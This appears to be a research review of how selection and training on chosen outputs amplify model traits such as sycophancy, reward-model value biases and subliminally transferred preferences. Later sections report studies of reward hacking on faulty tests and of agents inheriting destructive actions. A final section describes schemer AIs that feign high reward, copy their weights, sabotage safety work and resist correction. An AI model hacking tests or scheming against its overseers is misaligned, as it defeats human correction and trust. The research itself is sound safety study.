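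The ratio covers answers to many different prompts. Someone who asks the same question repeatedly may care more about variety among the answers to that question, which selection can raise or lower. If a model gives two answers equally often and one has the higher reward, two of its responses differ 50% of the time without selection and 37.5% of the time with best-of-2. If the model instead gives the higher-reward answer only 10% of the time, best-of-5 raises that to 41%, and the chance that two responses differ rises from 18% to 48%.

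Verma and colleagues also tested how selection affects a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize machine-written text. One of their two watermarks uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into two lists, then makes the words on one list slightly more likely. Such a pattern should have almost no relation to the reward, so selection should barely affect it. Across three models and both watermarks, best-of-2 changed the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by at most 0.008.

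The generator may have lost much of its diversity before selection begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a measure of variety in meaning was 62% lower after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Running the base model with the fine-tuned model's sampling settings lowered the measure by only 11%, so the settings explain little of the loss.

Rewards learned from human preferences can also suppress minority tastes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that KL-regularized training greatly over-represents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers that the base model writes equally often. An accurate reward model then scores the first answer 0.41 points higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the tilted distribution produces it 98% of the time. Best-of-n uses only the order of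 the rewards, so best-of-10 would return the first answer 99.9% of the time whether 51% or 99% of people preferred it.

### Agreement and political slant

The best evidence on how best-of-n affects honesty concerns sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward.

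Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-n to answers from an instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the reward's bias carried over from one model to another. An average over all the prompts could have shown little change, because it would have combined the rise with the fall. They also point out that selection has almost no effect where the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, since there are few alternatives to choose from.

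Political slant is present before selection. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked language models for policy recommendations and had GPT-4o mini label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Base models mostly gave left-leaning recommendations, and conversational models, which had further training, generally leaned further left. This comparison doesn't separate the slant of the candidates from the effect of choosing among them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that best-of-n can amplify a slant when a generator's better answers also tend to be slanted, even if the reward model doesn't favor the slant itself.

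### Values inherited by reward models

Pretraining can also influence selection through the scorer. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the original model's values survive this training.

In one study, ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2, scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. A dictionary from psychology classified the words as being about agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher.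 The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Different training data can't be the whole explanation. Earlier work by the same group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

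The underlying language models show the same split. Gemma 2 2B gives communion words a relatively high probability, and Llama 3.2 3B does the same for agency words, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. To find the largest differences between two models, Christian and colleagues treated one as if reward training had turned it into the other. The formula for the tilted distribution then implies a reward proportional to $\log(q/p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give a word. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

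$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

A word whose probability rises from 10% to 40% scores 0.35, while one that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost zero. The researchers calculated this score for "Freedom" and "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model. "Freedom" scored higher every time, so it was relatively more typical of Llama.

The next experiment tested whether more preference data removes the gap. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that mitigating the bias took about 100,000 or more.

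Training on many comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. Reward models built on Qwen favored communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and the gap remained after about 100,000 comparisons. Llama and Gemma versions of another design still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That design deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and this may also preserve its values.

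These experiments measured how scorers rank single words, but not how much best-of-n would change the values expressed in a page of advice. That also depends on how often the generator expresses each value and on how much the candidates differ in other ways, as the bold-text experiment showed.

### When generator and scorer share a base model

If the scorer inherits the preferences of the model that writes the candidates, the prior affects the outcome twice. As a simplified case, suppose the reward is a human judgement $r_0(y)$ plus a small multiple $\alpha$ of the answer's log-probability under the base model. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

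$$\pi(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_0(y)/\beta}.$$

If the base model writes two equally good answers in a ratio of 7 to 3, selection with an unbiased scorer keeps that ratio. If $\alpha = \beta$, the ratio becomes 49 to 9, so the more common answer's share rises from 70% to 84%. A habit that human judgement doesn't favor can therefore grow because it was already common. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that some such inherited preference exists, though they don't show that real rewards follow this formula.

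If the scorer comes from another model family, the extra factor becomes $\pi'(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, where $\pi'$ is the distribution of the scorer's base model. Selection then shifts the answers towards what that base model would usually write. This may offset the generator's habits, but may also introduce a preference that neither the generator nor the human judges had.

Developers often choose a reward model from the same family as the model whose answers it scores. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the recommended practice, so their ranking of chatbots concentrated on Llama models and used a reward model also built on Llama. Even after they corrected the reward model's formatting bias, it ranked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above a version of GPT-4. They suspect that it favored answers from its own family, but the ranking alone can't establish that.

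A more controlled experiment found that one model can pass a preference to another with the same base model, without a visible trace in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models, the students, to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been given a preference for one animal, either by an instruction or by fine-tuning. The student received only the judge's scores for its lists. To isolate the effect of the preference, the researchers compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal.

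The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. With invented words, the judges tended to favor strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, because that judge's preference affected its scores for different strings.

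The effects were small, typically a 7% change in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names, and in several combinations the animals that students actually named hardly changed. The transfer also requires training, whereas best-of-n doesn't change the generator's weights. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a related test in which the judge only labels which outputs are better, again with copies of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as judge and student. Kim and Choi cite evidence that such labels can carry a judge's traits too.

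Taking the scorer from a different model family may therefore block some hidden transfer, but it doesn't make the scorer neutral. The reward models in Christian and colleagues' study inherited values whichever family they came from.

### Properties nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published measurements of warmth, humor or formality before and after best-of-n on an ordinary model. The same is true of political slant, except in models that researchers had altered to link slant with quality. The best-of-2 measurements of diversity cover vocabulary across prompts. Nobody seems to have measured how much repeated answers to one prompt vary as n grows into the hundreds. Nor has anyone reported how often selected answers express agency or communion.

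Experiments also haven't tested how selection changes when the generator and reward model share a base model. An experiment could take one generator and one reward model from each of two model families, train both reward models on the same comparisons, and run all four combinations on the same prompts. Comparing the generators under the same reward model would show the effect of the candidates' prior, and comparing the reward models with the same generator would show the effect of the values they inherited from their base models.

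## Repeated selection: training on chosen outputs

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but when developers train a model on its selected outputs, the trained model becomes the prior for the next round. A bias too weak to notice in a single round can grow over repeated rounds until it dominates the model's writing.

### How ratios multiply

Suppose reviewers at the online shop approve 60% of the draft replies that contain a joke and 50% of the others, which is a pass-rate ratio of 1.2. The shop trains its model on the approved drafts, collects new drafts from the trained model, and repeats the cycle. If the model reproduces the mix in its training data and the reviewers keep their habits, every round multiplies the odds of a joke by 1.2:

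$$\text{odds after } k \text{ rounds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times 1.2^k.$$

| Rounds | Replies with a joke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 50 | 99% |

No single round raises the share by more than five percentage points. With a ratio of 1.05, jokes would take 94 rounds to appear in half of the replies.

Selection with a fixed pass mark doesn't compound like this. If a program always gives the same reply the same score, every reply in the training data would pass again. A model that copied the data perfectly would write only passing replies, so a second round with the same pass mark would change nothing. Ratios keep multiplying when the judgements vary, as the reviewers' do, or when the standard rises as the model improves.

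When best-of-n is repeated, the standard for selection rises each round because each answer is compared with others from the latest model. The selected answer's rank falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$. If the trained model copies that distribution, a second round gives $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$, and $k$ rounds give $u^{n^k}$. Repeating best-of-n for $k$ rounds is therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$. For example, five rounds of best-of-4 match one round of best-of-1,024 but need only 20 candidates per prompt.

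Over $k$ rounds, the cap on how much more likely any answer can become rises from $n$ to $n^k$, which is over a million after ten rounds of best-of-4. Overoptimization also sets in as it would with best-of-$n^k$, so a developer who looks only at the $n$ used in each round will underestimate the selection pressure. Pressure also accumulates under a KL penalty if each round measures distance from the latest model, so ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

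### Drift without selection

A property unrelated to the reward keeps its share on average, but each round trains on a limited sample, and chance moves the share a little each time. If the model copies $N$ examples per round, the standard deviation of the share after $k$ rounds is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right]}.$$

For a habit that starts in half of all replies, this comes to 21 percentage points after 20 rounds of 100 examples, but 2 points after 20 rounds of 10,000. Rare habits are more easily lost. If 1% of replies contain a joke, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that copied that sample exactly would never joke again. After enough rounds, jokes either disappear or, with a 1% chance, appear in every reply. Population geneticists use the same model for genes that don't affect survival.

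Sampling settings can also shift a property's frequency in the same direction each round. If a single token decides whether a reply contains a joke, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 raises the odds of a joke to the power 1.11 in each round. If 60% of replies contained jokes at the start, 76% would after ten rounds, even without selection.

### Reinforcement learning as repeated selection

The simplest way to train on chosen outputs is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines as training only on sampled solutions with the right final answer. Expert iteration repeats the cycle of sampling, selecting and training. Reinforcement learning (RL) is similar but takes much smaller steps, sampling new answers from the current model at each one.

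In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, an RL algorithm that gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0 amounts to sampling from the model and training on the right answers. They also prove that, of all the distributions that produce only right answers, rejection sampling gives the one closest to the original by KL divergence. This suggests that training on a model's own outputs should change behavior that the reward doesn't measure as little as the task allows.

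In a small experiment, a network had to report whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so the task didn't specify which even digit to choose. RL let the network keep its existing tendencies in choosing among them, while ordinary supervised training imposed an arbitrary set of labels. At the same accuracy, the network trained by RL forgot less of an earlier task, recognizing clothes. But supervised training forgot even less than RL when it used the correct labels closest to the network's existing tendencies.

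Language models showed the same pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. RL largely preserved the model's older skills, while supervised training on outside answers did not. An RL algorithm that learned only from right answers behaved much like GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, so the protection seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

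Their theorem for RL treats training as a series of exact projections, however, and ordinary gradient steps preserve proportions less well. Suppose a model has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer, the logarithm of its unnormalized probability. The average policy-gradient step is then

$$\Delta\theta_y \propto \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r}),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the model's current average reward. Two right answers earn the same reward, but the more common one gets a bigger push. If a model gives one right answer 20% of the time, another 10%, and a wrong answer 70%, rejection sampling keeps the right answers at two to one. By the time small gradient steps have made 99% of the answers right, the more common one accounts for about 93% of them.

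In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed a similar narrowing in small models they pretrained from scratch. The pretraining data was mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in its own format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. RL then rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems, regardless of format. Within the first pass over the problems, a model with 150 million parameters was using one format almost exclusively.

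The most accurate format usually won, as a pass-rate ratio would predict. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, a model with a similar starting mix settled on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate, and its accuracy then fell. Starting shares and accuracies were not enough to predict the result. Scale mattered too, since a model with a billion parameters moved to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format.

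RL also reduced variation in smaller habits. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used both single and double quotation marks around its program descriptions before RL, but only one style afterward. Python accepts both, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the change, though the broader push toward common answers might. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the minority formats with little loss of accuracy.

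### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and the model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding answers that matched a popular wrong one raised it by 24.1. The gain from random rewards is surprising because all answers have the same chance of passing when a coin toss decides every reward. Every pass-rate ratio is then 1, so selection should leave the model's habits unchanged on average.

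The researchers connected the gains to the model's habit, learned in pretraining, of reasoning in Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and they were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Keeping only right answers would have multiplied the odds of code by 2.2 and raised its share to about 80%. Random rewards select both kinds of answer at the same rate, a ratio of 1, so selection alone can't explain why they raised the share to over 90%.

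Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a feature of GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% loses the incentive to rise once it reaches 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

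More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, but the randomly rewarded model reached 70.8%, so its answers in at least one style must have become more accurate. The same rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits to strengthen.

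Other researchers explain the gains differently. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agrees that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but finds that predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. In Chen's explanation, the gains depend on how accurate the model already is, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training activates memorized answers to problems that had leaked into the pretraining data.

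The choice of training prompts also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, random rewards barely helped on one mathematics benchmark and hurt on another.

OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong mathematical habits, got worse in both cases. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the prompts. But the narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so the model saw each prompt far more often,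 and the experiment can't separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Each RL run lasted 500 steps.

| Version of the model | Average gain, right answers rewarded | Average gain, random rewards |
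|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of curated data | not compared here | +26.8 points |

Of the eight runs in the last average, four rose from 13.5% accuracy to between 59% and 77.5%, while the others gained little or lost ground. Chance drift may account for part of this. As a rough guide, if drift left average accuracy at 13.5%, at most 23% of runs could reach 59%. Half of these runs did, but eight runs is a small sample, and this was the best result among twelve versions from the same stage of training. Average changes across the twelve ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

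Mao and colleagues also directly tested whether outputs and rewards determine the result. They collected answers from each of the last two versions in the table, assigned the answers random rewards once, and trained both versions on the same data.

| Source of the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
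| End of pretraining | After curated data | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| After curated data | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| After curated data | After curated data | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

Unlike selection, which only reweights the outputs it has scored, a gradient update changes weights that the model uses for every output. It therefore also changes the probability of answers the model never sampled, and two models can generalize from the same chosen answers in different ways.

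The prompt's content can matter even when there is no problem to solve. Mao and colleagues trained another version on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the math problem, and some runs rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, every evaluation stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

### Behavior the base model rarely shows

With informative rewards, training can only reinforce behavior that appears in the model's outputs. Clay and colleagues tested this by changing the base rate of a film line about a box of chocolates. They trained two copies of each of four models, one to produce the line more often and one to avoid it. They then used RL to reward any output that contained the whole line.

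| Model | Unaltered: before RL | Unaltered: after RL | Raised: before RL | Raised: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the line stayed at 0.00% throughout. The largest model failed without help while a smaller one succeeded, so starting probability mattered more than size.

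Qwen3-1.7B did better with partial credit, reaching nearly 50% when the reward measured how closely an output resembled the line. In a second task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one hard competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, and having another model give credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Some of these solutions combined the steps in ways the worked example had not.

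Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behavior with "vanishing support" in the base model, but their results support a weaker claim. A success rate of 3.9% is about five right answers in 128 attempts, which is rare but not vanishing. The copy that did start near zero earned partial credit but never reached the right answer. A reward that credits each step toward a behavior also specifies that behavior. Nobody designs a reward to credit steps toward a side property, although a reward may do so by accident.

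In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary using a prior they knew exactly. They wrote nine million short puzzle games and trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, only on these games. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five unless the lock has changed, in which case only a hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that this one has is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

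Before RL, the models split their choices almost exactly this way, picking the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. RL rewarded only escaping the room, so it moved the models away from their prior and toward whichever tool was more likely to work. The hammer's share fell to 10% after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and rose to 77% after two.

The researchers then made early switching rare in the pretraining games. When the right switch appeared in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, the models learned it in 21 of 30 RL runs. When it appeared in at most one of every 232, all 90 runs failed at the original training budget. RL even cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because choosing the key kept earning rewards.

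Near the boundary, success depended on luck. In 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor was the expected number of groups, meaning sets of attempts at the same problem, in which at least one attempt switches and wins. With $G$ groups of $N$ attempts, and a chance $q$ that any one attempt does this, the expected number is

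$$G\left[1 - (1-q)^N\right].$$

About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of success, 10 gave 10%, and 80 gave 90%. If $q$ is one in a thousand and each group has 16 attempts, reaching 35 requires about 2,200 groups. If $q$ is one in a million, it requires about 2.2 million. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe, but in all twelve variations of the recipe, counting groups predicted success better than counting attempts or problems.

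A larger training budget therefore let models learn some behavior they could not learn with a smaller one. When the switch occurred in one in 232 decisions, models trained four to eight times as much learned it in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly as the count predicted. Showing each of 400 problems eight times instead of once also helped, raising the number of successful runs from one in ten to ten in ten.

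The skill also spread across rules. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet the probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success on the other rules had taught the model to change tools after repeated failure. Best-of-n can't carry a habit from one prompt to another in this way. A low base rate on one prompt is therefore weaker protection when training rewards the same general habit on other prompts.

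These results narrow a dispute over whether RL can teach anything new. Clay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models caught up with their RL-trained versions when both made many attempts at each problem, which suggests that RL mainly makes existing successes more frequent. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show that RL can do more than this in a small synthetic world, given enough early successes. Factors other than the base rate of complete success also matter. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two versions of OLMo-2 both began with 3.5% accuracy, but under the same reward for right answers, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. None of these studies shows ordinary pass-or-fail training producing a behavior whose base rate is effectively zero everywhere.

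### Traits that survive filtering

A developer can remove every output that displays an unwanted trait before training, but the remaining outputs still come from a model with that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that such outputs can pass the trait on to the model trained on them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continues sequences of numbers. A filter discards anything except correctly formatted numbers, and a "student" model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favorite animal much more often than it did before training.

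The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The filter checks only the format, so those changes remain. A student that starts from the same base model can pick up the preference as it learns to match the numbers. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

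The hidden signal doesn't seem to be a subtle meaning that a more careful reader could find. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text, which had passed strict checks for faithfulness. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

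Selecting training examples can pass on a trait even when the teacher model that has it wrote none of them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection as another form of this covert influence. The method picks comparisons from an existing dataset by how well they agree with the teacher, and the student trained on them acquires the trait.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Many of the experiments with open models use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but only 12.9% without it, compared with an average of 8.9% before any training. Nief and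 colleagues call the effect fragile, but Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI's models, although outsiders don't know the details of how those models are fine-tuned.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait survives many rounds of training. Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained to love owls, and each started a chain of models. Each model in a chain wrote number sequences, a filter removed any output containing words, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the rest to become the next model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

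After the first step, the odds of an owl fell by about 16% per generation. If the two effects simply combined, a pass-rate ratio of about 1.2 in favor of owls would have offset this decline. Mild selection might therefore sustain a trait that would otherwise fade. But Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced unusually usable data, so the rates may not be typical. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question. Checking outputs in only one setting could miss such a trait.

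Similar transfer can affect actions as well as tastes. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes agents that learned a preference for destructive actions from a teacher's filtered records. A second filter, which used a language model to look for destructive meaning, removed only one of 1,200 records. Transfer was 41.8% with the extra filter and 35.5% without it. There is no sign that the extra filter helped, but results varied too widely between runs to show that it made transfer worse.

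Answers can contain bad reasoning even when the reward used to select them scores outcomes correctly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post by Azarbal and collaborators, studied programming tasks with a faulty test. A model could solve the task honestly or "hack" it by writing special code to pass that test. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged hacking, drew ten answers per task, and selected honest ones. They removed any remaining hacks and trained the model on the resulting 146 answers, paired with a prompt that did not encourage hacking. The trained model hacked more often than before.

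The label covered the final code, so the reasoning before it was a side property. Half of the selected answers mentioned a test in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. To see how this can happen, suppose the encouraging prompt raises the share of answers that reason about tests from 10% to 70%, and 40% of those answers are honest, compared with 90% of the rest. Selecting honest answers lowers the share only to 51%, which is still five times its level under an ordinary prompt. Training on the selected answers then teaches the model to reason about tests without the encouraging prompt.

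Some commenters suspected that some hacks had gone undetected. The researchers had found and removed two or three that their automatic judge missed, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Commenters also suggested training on the final code without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning transmits the habit. The answers had some effect on other base models too, so the transfer isn't purely subliminal.

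Whether hacking rose or fell depended on how often the model hacked before training. Training on the same honest answers from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more often than it did after training on the answers with their original prompt.

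## Does the prior decide an AI's motives when many motives score equally well?

The score used for selection can fail to distinguish between motives, just as it can fail to distinguish between kinds of reasoning behind an answer. Suppose the online shop trains its reply-writing model until nearly every draft passes the accuracy check. The model might give the right delivery date because it aims to inform the customer or to satisfy the checker. Both aims produce the same drafts as long as the checker's records are right. If the model can tell that a record is wrong, it will give the true date if it aims to inform the customer, and the recorded date if it aims to satisfy the checker.

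### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a way to predict which motives training will produce. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes the AI more likely to reach for nearby trash. Patterns gain influence when the behavior they cause leads training to strengthen them. Which patterns prevail also depends on "implicit priors", a catch-all term for every other consideration.

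In this model, a motive is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as small as closing every bracket in a program. The model describes only behavior and leaves open whether the network contains a part resembling a goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects to judge how well a motive would do in training. For a coding agent, the code affects how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives it. The reward is the sum of these two numbers, and it determines which patterns still have influence once the AI is deployed. A motive is "fit" if pursuing it strengthens that motive. An AI that wants a high number in the training log can get one by passing tests, which also raises its reward. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen the motive.

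On this graph, three kinds of motive can be as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers seek reward or something closely tied to selection, such as keeping their influence after training. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers would probably keep following local incentives in deployment, which makes them somewhat easier to control. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misalignment of current AIs is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

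Schemers want something that selection makes possible, such as a world with more paperclips decades from now. They pursue high reward in training because it helps them reach deployment with their goal intact. Once deployed, they would probably seek power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal.

The remaining kind is a "kludge", a mixture of narrower drives that together earn a high reward. One drive might be to pass tests and another to please a particular reward model, and each might operate only in some situations. The behavior of such an AI in a new situation depends on which drives it has.

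One commenter objected that any of the three could lead to good or bad behavior in deployment. A schemer might be protecting good values, and a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process. Mallen replied that schemers are still far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, and that even a schemer with roughly good values would be a concern because it would resist correction.

### The argument from equal fitness

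The argument that the prior decides has two premises. Several motives lead to behavior that earns the same reward, and selection responds only to behavior. If both are true, selection can't favor one of these motives over another, so something else must decide among them.

For two motives $A$ and $B$, the argument resembles Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ after training})}{P(B \text{ after training})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{\text{selection for } A}{\text{selection for } B}.$$

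If the motives are equally fit, the last fraction is 1 and the prior odds remain.

Best-of-n preserves the proportions of equally rewarded answers, but that supports only part of the argument about motives. If a drive to help and a drive to satisfy the checker produce drafts with the same distribution of rewards, best-of-n doesn't change the share of answers that comes from each drive. In this case motive behaves like any other side property, except that nobody can label it by reading the drafts.

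Training changes the weights behind all later answers, and the new weights might rely on one drive for every task. The relevant prior is then a distribution over the networks that training could produce. A developer can estimate the prior over answers by sampling a thousand answers, but estimating the prior over networks would take many complete training runs. Some motives may also appear only during training, so not seeing them in the starting model's answers is weak evidence that they won't matter later.

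### How equal are the motives?

Small differences in fitness compound over training, as pass-rate ratios do over repeated rounds. A factor of 1.001 per update grows to about 22,000 after 10,000 updates. The argument therefore holds only if the motives are almost exactly equal in fitness or the training run is too short for the difference to matter.

Mallen and Shlegeris themselves give reasons to expect some motives to score better than others. A schemer might give up some reward to copy its weights elsewhere or to do poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a test for a real chance to seize power, and developers would then train the motive away or decline to deploy the AI. A kludge may lack a drive suited to a new training task. If the AI still knows what would earn reward, training then strengthens the more general motive. A kludge could still be enough if developers use only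 a few kinds of reward.

The motive developers intend is usually at a disadvantage when the reward is flawed. If a test contains an error, an AI that follows the instructions earns less reward than one that writes code to pass the faulty test. Developers can correct the test or change the instructions to permit what the test rewards. The second approach, called inoculation prompting, is meant to help the motive of following instructions survive training.

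But a motive can survive training without being the fittest, because training usually stops well short of the best possible behavior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as one factor in forecasting an AI's motives and weigh it against the prior.

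### Selection by tests other than the reward

Developers also choose models by how they behave outside training. In an "honest test", developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that developers would then try to remove the tendency. An AI that wanted influence in deployment would decline. This test therefore separates two motives that may earn equal reward in training.

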